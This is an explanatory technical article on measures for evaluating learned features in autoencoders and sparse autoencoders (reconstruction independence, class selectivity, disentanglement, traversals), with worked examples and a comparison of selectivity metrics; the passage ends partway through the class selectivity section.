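# Four measures of learned features: reconstruction independence, class selectivity, disentanglement and latent traversal effects

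## What the four measures ask of a learned feature

In machine learning, a learned feature is a quantity that a neural network learns to compute from its input during training. A network that processes photographs may compute a number that rises with the size of the object in view, and a language model may compute one that rises when the text is about law. Researchers extract such features to try to describe what a network does in terms people understand. A feature that represents only one thing would also let them change that thing without changing the rest. Because no one specifies these features in advance, researchers have to examine them after training and judge how good each one is.

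The four measures describe how a learned feature contributes to rebuilding the input, which class of inputs it responds to, whether it follows a single property of the data, and what happens when someone changes the feature. A feature can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Autoencoders and their features

Many of the features that researchers study come from autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network made of an encoder, which maps the input to a list of numbers called the code, and a decoder, which maps the code back to an approximation of the input. Training adjusts both parts until the output resembles the input. In the classic design, the code is shorter than the input, which forces the network to keep meaningful patterns and drop noise (Baker and Li, 2025, *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*).

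A variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013, replaces the fixed code with probability distributions. For each input the encoder outputs a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for every coordinate i of the code, and the decoder receives a random draw from those distributions. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for departing from a simple prior, usually a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) for each coordinate. With that prior the penalty, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

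½ Σ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − log σᵢ²).

The penalty is zero only when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1 for all inputs, so that the code carries no information. A code that carries information therefore incurs a penalty, which training balances against accuracy.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually has a code much longer than its input, with only a few coordinates active at a time. Its input is normally the internal activations of another network, such as a language model. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) sets out the basic form. The encoder computes h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the decoder computes x̂ = W_D h + b_D. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|hᵢ|, whose second term pushes most coordinates to zero. The reconstruction is a weighted sum of the columns of W_D (plus a constant), so each coordinate of the code has its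 own direction in the other network's activation space.

A feature here is one coordinate of the code, or the corresponding direction, whether or not it has an interpretation. This neutral sense is more convenient when the interpretation is in doubt. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) call a coordinate a latent, and call it a feature only once it has an interpretation. Other authors use "feature" for the property in the world that the network represents. Here, a known property by which the data vary, such as the size of an object or the tense of a verb, is called a factor. Researchers who study language models more often use the term "concept", meaning a factor that people can name.

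### Why one feature can respond to unrelated things

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated properties. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a network representing more properties than it has dimensions. The paper's smallest example stores two properties, f₁ and f₂, in one number. Each is independently present (1) in a fraction p of inputs and absent (0) in the rest, and the network keeps only h = f₁ − f₂. A unit that holds h responds to both properties, but little is lost when they are rare. A decoder can take the positive part of h as f₁ and the positive part of −h as f₂, and it is wrong only when both are present, which happens with probability p². It recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each property's variance, or about 95% at p = 0.05. The best linear decoder recovers half, however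 rare the properties are.

SAEs are meant to undo this kind of sharing by giving the properties more coordinates. However, a unit can also be polysemantic when there are enough coordinates for every property. Suppose two properties lie along perpendicular directions in a two-dimensional space, and the axes of the two neurons are at 45° to them. Each neuron then responds to both properties, but no information is lost, and rotating the axes separates the properties again. Shi and colleagues do not count this as superposition, because the definition they adopt requires the properties' directions to overlap (have a nonzero inner product) and a single decoder to still recover each property to within a stated tolerance.

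Observing that a feature responds to two things does not show why it does. If the cause is crowding, adding features may help. If the cause is a rotation, the model already has the right number of features, but they point in the wrong directions.

### Four questions and what it takes to answer them

| Measure | Question about the feature | What an answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction independence | Does its contribution to the rebuilt input stay the same whatever the other features do? | A decoder |
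| Class selectivity | Does it respond more to one class of inputs than to the others? | Class labels |
| Disentanglement | Does it track at most one factor? | Known values of the factors |
| Latent traversal effects | Does changing it, with the other features held fixed, have the same effect everywhere? | The ability to set the feature and observe the result |

Which measure a researcher can use depends largely on the last column. Class labels are common in image data, but known factor values are much rarer and exist mainly in program-generated datasets such as dSprites, which contains drawings of simple shapes with recorded position, scale and rotation. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, name the lack of such ground truth as a main obstacle to evaluating VAEs. The problem is worse for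 language models, since nobody has a list of their true internal features. Karvonen and colleagues note that researchers train SAEs on proxies, namely sparsity and reconstruction accuracy.

A latent traversal requires only a decoder and a person to inspect the output, so it can be used on data without known factors. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) called inspecting traversals the only viable option for such data at the time. It also noted that the method is laborious, because a fair judgement would require looking at many traversals, over several starting images, random seeds and stages of training.

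These requirements also limit what a high score can support. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. The lowest claim is that a property is statistically present in the activations. Higher levels include the claims that its direction has been correctly identified and that intervening on it changes behaviour by the claimed route. The highest is that an account built on such features predicts cases it was not fitted to. Class selectivity and the usual disentanglement scores use only a feature's responses, so they cannot show what the feature does. A traversal does intervene, but in a VAE it acts on the VAE's own decoder. To learn whether a language model uses an SAE feature, researchers have to put the changed value back into the working model and observe what follows, which is called steering.

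The four measures come from different literatures and have no agreed definition as a set. Even within one literature, papers use different lists of measures. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) evaluates SAEs by the language model's loss when it runs on the reconstruction, whether expected features appear, whether a simple explanation fits a feature's activity, and how few outputs change when a feature is removed. SAEBench has eight metrics in four groups (concept detection, interpretability, reconstruction and feature disentanglement). Its disentanglement tests remove or alter features rather than score them against known factors. The survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022) uses "disentanglement" to mean that each feature captures at most one factor.

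No published paper appears to report all four measures on the same features. *Structure-aware retinal disentanglement reveals the genetic architecture of ocular and systemic diseases*, a study of eye images from the UK Biobank, reports disentanglement scores, image-quality scores for the reconstructions, and traversals of each feature over three standard deviations in both directions. The image-quality scores rate the whole reconstruction, which can be perfect even when the features' contributions depend heavily on each other. Because retinal traits correlate, the study scored disentanglement against uncorrelated combinations of the measured traits. Under that choice, a feature that exactly follows one original trait could count as a mixture.

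### Senses of "independent" and "selective"

Papers on learned features use "independent" for at least three properties. Two features are statistically independent if the value of one gives no information about the value of the other across the data. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) pursue this in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* by minimising the entropy of the code over batches of inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) has an "independence loss" that penalises only linear dependence between two sets of concept representations. The absence of linear dependence is a weaker condition than statistical independence. For example, a standard normal variable and its square have zero correlation, although the first determines the second.

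Two features are independent in reconstruction when each one's contribution to the decoder's output doesn't depend on the value of the other. Suppose one feature sets the width of a drawn rectangle and another sets its height. The two may vary independently across the data, but they aren't independent in reconstruction, because the number of dark pixels that an extra unit of width adds depends on the height. Even strongly correlated features can be independent in this sense, for example if each fills in a different pixel.

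Independence under steering means that changing one feature inside a working model does not affect the concepts attached to other features. This seems close to what Karvonen and colleagues mean when they describe the ideal SAE as producing "independently composable units". An SAE's decoder is a plain sum, so a given change in one feature always adds the same vector to the activations. But the language model's later layers are nonlinear, so the same vector can have different effects in different contexts.

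These properties can occur together. *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective* (2024) compares models trained on dSprites with and without a constraint of statistical independence. In the unconstrained model, traversing the rotation feature also changed the shape, and traversing horizontal position changed the rotation. The images shown from the constrained model had neither side effect. This is evidence that the constraint can help, though the comparison was only by eye, and features can satisfy such a constraint perfectly and still mix factors.

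"Selective" is no tidier. A feature may be selective for a class, for a factor, or in its effect. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), a study of SAEs for images, gives a neat pair of examples. The images that most activate its feature 511 come from gull-like classes, while feature 3067 responds to an attribute of the head and throat that occurs across classes. A measure of class selectivity would tend to mark down the second feature, although a person can see what it is about. (Both readings rest on the most strongly activating images, which say little about weaker responses.)

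Selectivity in effect depends on what changes after an intervention. *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* (2026) uses a "targeted change index", which is higher when swapping part of a learned description of a person's skill mostly changes the behaviour that part is meant to govern. A test from *RAVEL* (2024), which Karvonen and colleagues adapted for SAEs, applies the idea to facts in a language model. The experimenter copies selected feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan, then checks whether it still says that people speak French in Paris.

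A feature can respond very selectively and still have no effect on the model's output. Menon and colleagues trained small language models on artificial grammars, including one for arithmetic expressions, and found an SAE feature that was active exactly when one more expression would complete the sequence. They then held the feature at its largest value, at zero, and at the negative of its largest value. In the examples they list, the sequences needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the model produced the correct number under every setting. A feature for adjectives in a simple English grammar also had no effect. The models had only two layers, so the result does not show how common such features are in large models, but it does show that we cannot infer a feature's effect from what it responds to.

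### Two encoders for the same data

To illustrate these distinctions, suppose each input is a pair of numbers (s, b) describing a disc, where s is its size and b is its brightness, both in standard deviations from the average. The two factors are s and b, which are independent standard normal variables across the data.

Encoder A outputs the factors as they are, (s, b). Encoder B outputs

u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2.

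A and B both allow perfect reconstruction. A's decoder returns its code unchanged, and B's computes s = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2. SAEs trained on real activations reconstruct them imperfectly, and *RAVEL* warns that the larger the reconstruction loss, the less faithful the method is to the model under study.

A disc with s = 1 and b = 0.5 gives u ≈ 1.06 and v ≈ 0.35. A smaller, brighter disc with s = 0.5 and b = 1 gives the same u but v ≈ −0.35, so u alone cannot distinguish them. Encoder B is the 45° rotation from Shi and colleagues' account with one axis flipped. Its features are polysemantic, but the directions for size and brightness remain perpendicular and there is no superposition.

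B's features are also statistically independent, because they are jointly normal and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Each has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, so the codes from A and B have exactly the same distribution. *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) traces this problem to the rotational symmetry of the standard normal prior and proposes a prior without that symmetry.

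The usual training penalties do not distinguish the encoders either. If a VAE's standard deviations are fixed at 1, its penalty is half the sum of the squared means, which is the same for both encoders because u² + v² = s² + b² for every disc. The SAE penalty, the sum of absolute values, varies from disc to disc but averages about 1.60 for both encoders (ignoring that a basic SAE's features cannot be negative).

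This is a simple instance of a general result. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proved that, without built-in assumptions about both the models and the data, no method is guaranteed to find disentangled features from unlabelled data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that one can construct two generative models that produce the same distribution of data, even though the hidden variables of one are entangled with those of the other. Features that are disentangled with respect to one model must then be entangled with respect to the other, and more data does not help.

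The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data may have structure, such as sparsity, that favours one encoder over the other. If size and brightness were usually zero and rarely departed from it together, most discs would resemble s = 2, b = 0, for which the sum of absolute values is 2 under A and about 2.83 under B. A sparsity penalty would then favour A. VAE training can also favour some orientations, but *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (2026) finds that it can do so without giving each physical factor its own axis. A preferred orientation therefore doesn't guarantee that training has found encoder A. Comparing the features with known values of s and b would test this directly.

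## Reconstruction independence: what each feature adds to the rebuilt input

To test reconstruction independence, a researcher can remove a feature, rebuild the input, and measure how much worse the result is. Repeating the test with a second feature also missing shows whether the first feature's contribution depends on the second.

An SAE's decoder is a sum, so feature i adds its activation fᵢ times its direction dᵢ regardless of the other features. In that literal sense, the features of every SAE are perfectly independent. But how much this vector improves the reconstruction can depend on the other features, since what two features add may partly overlap. Squared error reflects this overlap.

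### Removing one feature, then two

Let r = x − x̂ be the residual, the part of the input that the reconstruction misses. Setting feature i to zero takes fᵢdᵢ out of the reconstruction, so the residual becomes r + fᵢdᵢ. The squared error rises from |r|² to |r + fᵢdᵢ|², an increase of

Δᵢ = 2fᵢ(r·dᵢ) + fᵢ²|dᵢ|².

This increase is the feature's leave-one-out error. Removing features i and j together leaves the residual r + fᵢdᵢ + fⱼdⱼ, and expanding the square gives

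Δᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ + 2fᵢfⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ).

The last term is the interaction. It is zero when the two directions are perpendicular or when either feature is inactive on the input.

Suppose two features have unit directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), both activations are 1, and there is no residual. Removing either feature raises the squared error by 1. Removing both raises it by 3.2, because the interaction, 2d₁·d₂, adds 1.2 to the two separate increases. If d₂ were (−0.6, 0.8) instead, the interaction would be −1.2, and removing both would raise the error by only 0.8, less than removing either one alone. This happens because the two features partly cancel, so each is needed to correct the other.

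When the reconstruction is imperfect, a leave-one-out error can be negative. If fᵢ = 1, |dᵢ| = 1 and r·dᵢ = −0.6, removing the feature changes the error by −0.2, so the reconstruction is better without it. In SAEs trained with a penalty on absolute activations, the residual tends to increase leave-one-out errors instead. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) describe in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* how this penalty makes the activations systematically too small. If a code exactly minimises |x − x̂|² + λΣ|fᵢ|, every active feature has r·dᵢ = λ/2 and a leave-one-out error of λfᵢ + fᵢ²|dᵢ|². The shrinkage adds the λfᵢ term, but the residual does not affect the interaction between features.

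We can divide the interaction by fᵢ²|dᵢ|² + fⱼ²|dⱼ|² to compare pairs of different sizes. The result lies between −1 and 1. It equals the cosine of the angle between the directions when the two contributions have the same length. In the first example, it is 1.2/2 = 0.6.

The average interaction over a dataset is 2(dᵢ·dⱼ) times the mean of fᵢfⱼ. It therefore depends on how much the directions overlap and on how often and how strongly the features are active together. Most of the measures that take less compute use only one of these two factors.

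If every interaction is zero and the reconstruction is exact, removing a set of features raises the reconstruction error by the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. The same idea works for groups of features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers properties that each occupy a subspace of several dimensions, as an angle might. The paper assumes that each SAE feature responds to only one property, that its direction lies in that property's subspace, and that different subspaces are perpendicular. The training loss then splits into one term per property. Features within a group may overlap freely, so a large interaction between two features isn't always a fault, because they may represent the same property together.

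### Duplicates and re-encoding

Leave-one-out errors can badly understate the importance of a direction that several features share. Suppose an SAE has two identical features with direction (1, 0), and it represents the input (1, 0) by setting each to 0.5. Removing one feature gives a squared error of 0.25, while removing both gives 1. With ten identical features at 0.1 each, removing any one gives a squared error of only 0.01. A researcher who ranked features by leave-one-out error might discard all ten and lose the whole input.

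These figures hold the other activations fixed after the removal, so they measure what the feature was contributing. Refitting the other activations instead measures only the part of that contribution they cannot replace. In the example with two duplicates, the remaining duplicate rises to 1 and the error returns to zero, so neither seems to matter. Refitting removes only some of the error when features partly overlap. After the removal of feature 2 in the earlier example, the best new value for f₁ is 1.6, which cuts the error from 1 to 1 − 0.6² = 0.64.

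Whether removing a feature changes the other activations depends on the architecture. A basic SAE computes each activation separately from the input, so deleting one decoder direction does not change the others' activations. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest activations on each input. If the researcher removes a feature before that selection, the next largest activation takes its place and may offset some of the added error. Running the damaged reconstruction through the encoder again would be a different test and would give another result. A leave-one-out error is hard to interpret unless the paper states which of these procedures it used.

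Some training objectives encourage duplicate features. Baker and Li give the simple example of a penalty on squared activations. If feature directions have length 1, a single feature that carries a component of size c incurs a penalty of c², but two identical features that share it equally incur only 2(c/2)² = c²/2. A penalty on absolute values is c in both cases, and a limit on the number of active features favours the single feature.

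*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows, for a pair of features, that the usual sparsity penalties can still produce directions that overlap without being identical. Suppose a general feature for mathematics should have activation 3 on a text about algebra, and a perpendicular feature for what is specific to algebra should have activation 4. A penalty on absolute values is then 7. A single feature that points along their combination reduces the penalty to √(3² + 4²) = 5 and leaves one feature active instead of two. Its direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the general feature, which is now inactive on algebra (a form of feature absorption). The replacement is exact only if the two components always occur in the same proportion. When they nearly do, the reduction in the penalty can outweigh the small loss in accuracy.

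### Comparing decoder directions

An SAE with 65,536 features has about 2.1 billion pairs, and measuring how each pair interacts over many inputs takes a lot of computation. Researchers more often compare only the decoder directions, using the cosine (dᵢ·dⱼ)/(|dᵢ||dⱼ|).

The simplest summary is the mean absolute cosine over all pairs of feature directions. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, report it for SAEs trained on the 1,024-dimensional output of a sentence-embedding model. The mean was 0.037 with 4,096 features and 0.041 with 12,288, which they interpret as showing that the learned directions are structurally independent. However, random directions in 1,024 dimensions have a mean absolute cosine of about √(2/(1024π)) ≈ 0.025, so the reported values are small mostly because the space has many dimensions. The directions in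 the largest SAE overlap about 1.6 times as much as random ones.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tried using the mean and maximum cosine similarity between feature directions to check whether SAE features stood for separate kinds of reasoning. The values were close to 1 for every SAE configuration, so the paper dropped the measure and compared the meanings of the categories instead. A large component shared by all the directions can produce such values even if the features have different roles.

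Duplicates can also go unnoticed in a mean. If each of 12,288 features had one exact copy in the SAE, the copies would raise the mean by less than 0.0001. The average maximum cosine avoids this by averaging only the cosines between each feature and its nearest neighbour. Jin and colleagues used it to compare SAEs with 65,536 features, trained on the twelfth layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Their own training method penalises each feature and its nearest neighbour by an amount that increases with their squared cosine and the size of both activations over a batch. It gave the lowest average maximum, slightly below OrtSAE, which penalises the cosine directly. Both were well below an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, which selects the largest activations across a batch. Applying the penalty to all pairs worsened the reconstruction and increased the overlap.

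The largest survey of decoder overlap is Zhang and Wang's *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which examined more than 600 SAEs. They compared decoder directions because these determine what a feature adds to the reconstruction, while the encoder's weights determine when it is active. They counted two features as redundant if the cosine between their decoder directions exceeded 0.7, and ranked features by dominance, meaning a feature's average share of the total activation. In the median SAE, features in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature, so the overlap is concentrated among the features that matter most for the reconstruction. The cosine is only a moderate guide to meaning, however, as its rank correlation with the similarity of the features' written explanations was 0.42.

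Two features can have similar directions but almost no interaction. In one SAE that Zhang and Wang studied, a feature that responded to the definite article and another that responded to possessives such as "whose" had a decoder cosine of 0.74. In the sample they were active 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. The interaction term was therefore zero on nearly every input, and a leave-one-out test would treat the features as separate. Yet each adds a similar vector when it is active, and adding the same amount of either direction to the language model changed its output in very similar ways. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. They found that 21.5% of pairs with closely aligned decoder directions were active at largely separate positions.

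The cosine and the interaction can differ without either being wrong, because the cosine shows that two SAE features share one direction, while the interaction measures whether that overlap affects the removal test on real inputs.

### Comparing activations

Correlation, by contrast, depends on the activations and not on the directions. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) adds a training penalty on the squared distance between the correlation matrix and the identity matrix to prevent redundant components. That model has no decoder, so measures based on reconstruction can't be applied to it.

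Total correlation, a stricter measure, is the sum of the features' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. It is zero only when the features are statistically independent. For jointly normal features it equals −½ log det C, where C is the correlation matrix. Two such features with a correlation of 0.6 have a total correlation of −½ log(1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.22.

Neither correlation nor total correlation can replace the interaction in an SAE. Suppose two independent features each have activation 1 on 10% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Their correlation and total correlation are both zero, but they are active together on 1% of inputs. If their directions are those of the first example, the interaction on each of those inputs is 1.2. These interactions can't cancel in the average, because SAE activations are never negative. In a VAE, features take both signs, so the interactions between uncorrelated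 features can be large on individual inputs and still cancel in the average.

### Why an overcomplete code cannot be orthogonal

A code is overcomplete when it has more features than the input has dimensions, as in most SAEs. An m-dimensional space can hold at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so some pairs of features must overlap. For example, three evenly spread directions in a plane are 120° apart, so each pair has a cosine of −0.5.

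The Welch bound gives the minimum amount of overlap. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, use it together with a measure called mean self-coherence, which is the average squared inner product over all pairs of different features. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, put the directions into a matrix D as its columns. The sum of all squared inner products, including each direction with itself, is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of DDᵀ. There are m of these eigenvalues and they add up to n, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, and is then n²/m. Subtracting the n self-products and dividing by the number of ordered pairs gives

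mean self-coherence ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1)).

For three directions in a plane, the minimum is 1/4, which matches the cosines of −0.5. For 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, the minimum is about 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.02.

That minimum is small, but an input has many interactions. Suppose 20 features of equal strength are active, and their single-feature terms add up to 20. If all 190 pairs had a cosine of 0.02, the interactions would add nearly 8. If the signs were random, the interactions would mostly cancel and typically come to about 0.6. However, features that are active together need not overlap at all, since 20 perpendicular directions fit easily into 2,304 dimensions. An overcomplete code could confine its overlaps to features that never occur together.

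Trained SAEs do not get close to the minimum overlap without a penalty. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned SAEs of this size on mathematical text, with and without a penalty on the inner products between decoder directions. Overlap was greatest without the penalty and fell steadily as they strengthened it. They then adapted the language model to each fixed decoder, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems did not differ significantly between the versions. Because they retrained the model around the SAE, this result does not show whether a more orthogonal decoder would reduce accuracy in a model that had not been retrained. Their theory also gives an upper bound on how much changing one feature can disturb the others. The bound is proportional to the mean self-coherence, so high overlap permits a large disturbance but does not prove that one occurs.

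Strong overlap also leaves the activations poorly determined. If two features are identical, activations of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same reconstruction as 1 and 0. If their directions are only nearly parallel, a small change in the input can shift the best solution a long way. Chaudhry and colleagues tested the consequences on synthetic data with 1,024 true directions in 256 dimensions, 16 of them active on each input, and controlled how similar the directions were. With unrelated directions, all the SAE designs they compared worked reasonably well. With an expected cosine of about 0.9 between directions, over 95% of the features in TopK SAEs at typical sparsity levels stopped responding to any input. Their own design, which penalises squared activations to stabilise the code, still lost about 41% of its features.

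### Decoders that are not sums

In a VAE the decoder is usually a nonlinear network g, so the vector that a feature adds can depend on the other features. The mixed second derivative ∂²g/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ measures how fast the effect of feature i changes as feature j changes. The rectangle in the earlier example, with width w and height h, has wh dark pixels, and the mixed second derivative of wh is 1. If the mixed derivative is zero everywhere, the decoder is a sum of terms that each depend on at most one of the two features.

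The squared error has a mixed second derivative as well, and it connects the nonlinear case to the earlier one:

∂²|r|²/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ = 2(∂g/∂zᵢ · ∂g/∂zⱼ) − 2r·(∂²g/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ).

For a linear decoder, the second term is zero and the first is 2(dᵢ·dⱼ). Multiplying this by the two activations gives the earlier interaction. For a nonlinear decoder, features can interact because they change the output in overlapping directions or because one alters the effect of the other. The vectors ∂g/∂zᵢ replace the decoder directions and are the columns of the decoder's Jacobian, its matrix of first derivatives.

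*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) defines a contrast at each point as the sum of the logarithms of these columns' lengths minus the logarithm of the absolute determinant of the Jacobian. The contrast is zero when the columns are perpendicular and positive otherwise, and its average over the data is a global score. For the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the lengths are 1 and the determinant is 0.8, so the contrast is −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22. The total correlation of two normal features with correlation 0.6 has the same value because it uses the same formula, applied to the statistics of the data instead of the angles between columns.

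The criterion was introduced because statistically independent features can still mix the factors. The Darmois construction is a standard way to produce such features for nonlinear mixtures. According to *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022), Darmois solutions have a strictly positive contrast, so the criterion can rule them out where statistical independence cannot. The contrast does not depend on the order or scale of the features, which no such method could recover.

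A decoder can have perpendicular columns without being additive. Suppose a decoder places a dot in a plane from its distance ρ and angle θ, as (ρ cos θ, ρ sin θ). Changing the distance moves the dot along the radius, and changing the angle moves it at right angles to the radius, so the contrast is zero everywhere. But the same change in angle moves the dot twice as far when the distance is twice as large. Conversely, a decoder that adds features along the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) is additive, but its columns overlap. A report of "independence" for a nonlinear decoder therefore has to specify whether the term refers to perpendicular columns or to additivity.

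Two criteria come from work on images with several objects, where each object has its own group of features. For each output value, such as a pixel, compositional contrast multiplies the sizes of the derivatives with respect to two groups, then adds up the products. It is zero only if no pixel responds to more than one group. Interaction asymmetry is less strict. It requires features of the same object to interact in more complex ways than features of different objects, expressed as mixed derivatives that vanish between groups but not within them. For example, the width and height of one rectangle may interact, as long as neither interacts in the same way with another rectangle's features.

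Jacobians can also describe how features affect a network's next layer instead of a reconstruction. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) uses them to look for features that interact sparsely across layers. Its method starts at the final layer and works backwards. At each layer, it first rotates the activations onto their principal components, drops directions with almost no variance, and rescales the rest to unit variance. It then computes the derivatives of the next layer's features for every data point, stacks them into one matrix, and rotates the activations onto that matrix's right singular vectors, dropping directions that don't affect the next layer. The columns of the stacked Jacobian are then perpendicular, so overlaps between features' effects cancel over the whole dataset, though not necessarily at each point.

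Bushnaq and colleagues compared the result with principal components. In a small CIFAR-10 image classifier, the new features had sparser interactions, meaning that the researchers could delete more connections between layers without losing accuracy. In two language models, GPT2-small and a model trained on simple children's stories, the interactions remained fairly dense and the features were no easier to interpret. The method may have failed there because of superposition, since it allows no more features than dimensions. The failure also shows that features can have perpendicular effects on the next layer and still be hard to understand.

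### What a perfect score leaves open

Both encoders for size and brightness pass the removal test. Encoder B's decoder directions are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, which are perpendicular, so its features do not interact and the contrast from independent mechanism analysis is zero. For a disc with s = 1 and b = 0.5, removing A's features one at a time raises the reconstruction error by 1 and 0.25, and removing B's raises it by 1.125 and 0.125. Both pairs add up to 1.25, and the measure does not rank one division above the other.

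Compositional contrast does separate A from B if we treat each feature as its own group. It is 0 for A, where each output depends on one feature, and 1 for B, where each output depends on both. But this result depends on the example describing the input by size and brightness. If the input were given as u and v instead, compositional contrast would favour B.

A code made of raw pixels shows most plainly how the results depend on the input's coordinates. Each feature is the value of one pixel, and the decoder puts it back in its place. The reconstruction is exact, the directions are perpendicular, and no pixel affects another, so the code gets a perfect score on the removal test, decoder cosines, mixed derivatives and compositional contrast. Yet the value of one pixel doesn't track any factor such as the size of an object. Zhang and Wang consider patches of pixels useful units for explaining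 image models, because a person can usually see what a patch shows. But their argument is about where the model found its evidence, and it doesn't show that a pixel's brightness has a meaning of its own. The individual neurons of a language model also form such a code, with one perpendicular axis each, although many of them are polysemantic.

Less overlap didn't make features easier to explain in Jin and colleagues' experiments either. They had one language model write a description of each feature and another use the description to predict where the feature would be active. The average score was 0.924 with their penalty and 0.921 for the ordinary BatchTopK SAE, although the penalty substantially reduced decoder overlap. They also caution that the penalty may suppress legitimate features whose directions are moderately aligned. If the properties a network represents do overlap, as the true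 directions did in Chaudhry and colleagues' synthetic data, a perfectly orthogonal code would misdescribe them.

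## Class selectivity: the index and the experiments on selective units

Class selectivity measures what a feature responds to by comparing its activations across labelled classes of inputs. Tests of reconstruction independence don't measure this, so a code made of raw pixels passes all of them. Steering selectivity instead concerns the effects of changing a feature.

Most experiments on class selectivity use image classifiers. The features are the network's own units, where a unit is either a single neuron or a feature map (all the outputs of one learned filter across the image). The experiments need no autoencoder, but the same formulas work for SAE features.

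### The index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted their index from neuroscience, where researchers use similar ones to describe how strongly a cell prefers one stimulus to others, for example one direction of motion. They average a unit's activation over all the test images of each class. If m_max is the largest of these class means and m_rest is the mean over the remaining classes, the index is

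(m_max − m_rest) / (m_max + m_rest).

Suppose a unit has class means of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0. Then m_rest is 0.2 and the index is 0.7/1.1 ≈ 0.64. A unit with the same mean for every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1. For a feature map, Morcos and colleagues first average the activation over all positions in the image. A dead unit, which never activates, would give 0/0, so they set its index to 0. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) get the same result by adding a small constant to the denominator.

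The index depends only on the ratio of the two means. If m_max is k times m_rest, the index is (k − 1)/(k + 1). An index of 0.5 means that the preferred class activates the unit three times as strongly as the rest do on average, and an index of 0.9 means 19 times. Multiplying all activations by a constant doesn't change the index, so researchers can compare units whose activations have different scales. Adding a constant does change it. If the unit above had an activation 1 higher on every image, its index would fall from 0.64 to 0.23, although it would distinguish the classes as well as before.

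### Precision, correlation and entropy

Precision depends only on the images that activate a unit most. Bolei Zhou and others introduced it in a 2015 study. They took the top 60 images for each unit and calculated the share with the same label. They called a unit an object detector if that share exceeded 0.75.

Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, used two other measures on SAE features. The first is the Pearson correlation, across all images, between a feature's activation and the presence of a class label. The highest of these correlations is the feature's top-class correlation. The second is the entropy across classes, −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ, where pⱼ is the absolute value of the feature's correlation with class j divided by the sum of the absolute values for all classes. The entropy is low when a feature correlates with only a few classes.

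These measures can give completely different results for the same feature. The table below gives the scores of five invented features on ten classes of 1,000 images each. Precision here uses the top 1,000 images, with ties broken at random, and the highest possible entropy is 3.32 bits.

| The feature's activation | Index | Precision | Top-class correlation | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
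| 1 on every image of class A, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.58 |
| 1 on a single image of class A, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 2.58 |
| 1 on classes A and B, 0 elsewhere | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 3.00 |
| 1 on class A, 0.9 elsewhere | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 2.58 |
| 1 on class A, 0 on class B, 0.5 elsewhere | 0.38 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

A feature that fires on one in a thousand images of class A, and on no images of other classes, has an index of 1 because m_rest is zero, even though it misses 99.9% of the class. Leavitt and Morcos describe a similar unit that responds to ten cat images and nothing else. Its index is 1 but its precision is only 0.11, because the other 990 of its top 1,000 images are tied at zero activation and only about a tenth of them are cats. This failure matters especially for SAEs, because training makes their features rarely active. Any feature that fires on just one test image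 has an index of 1, whatever the image shows. Reporting how many images activate each feature, or what share of its preferred class activates it, would reveal such cases.

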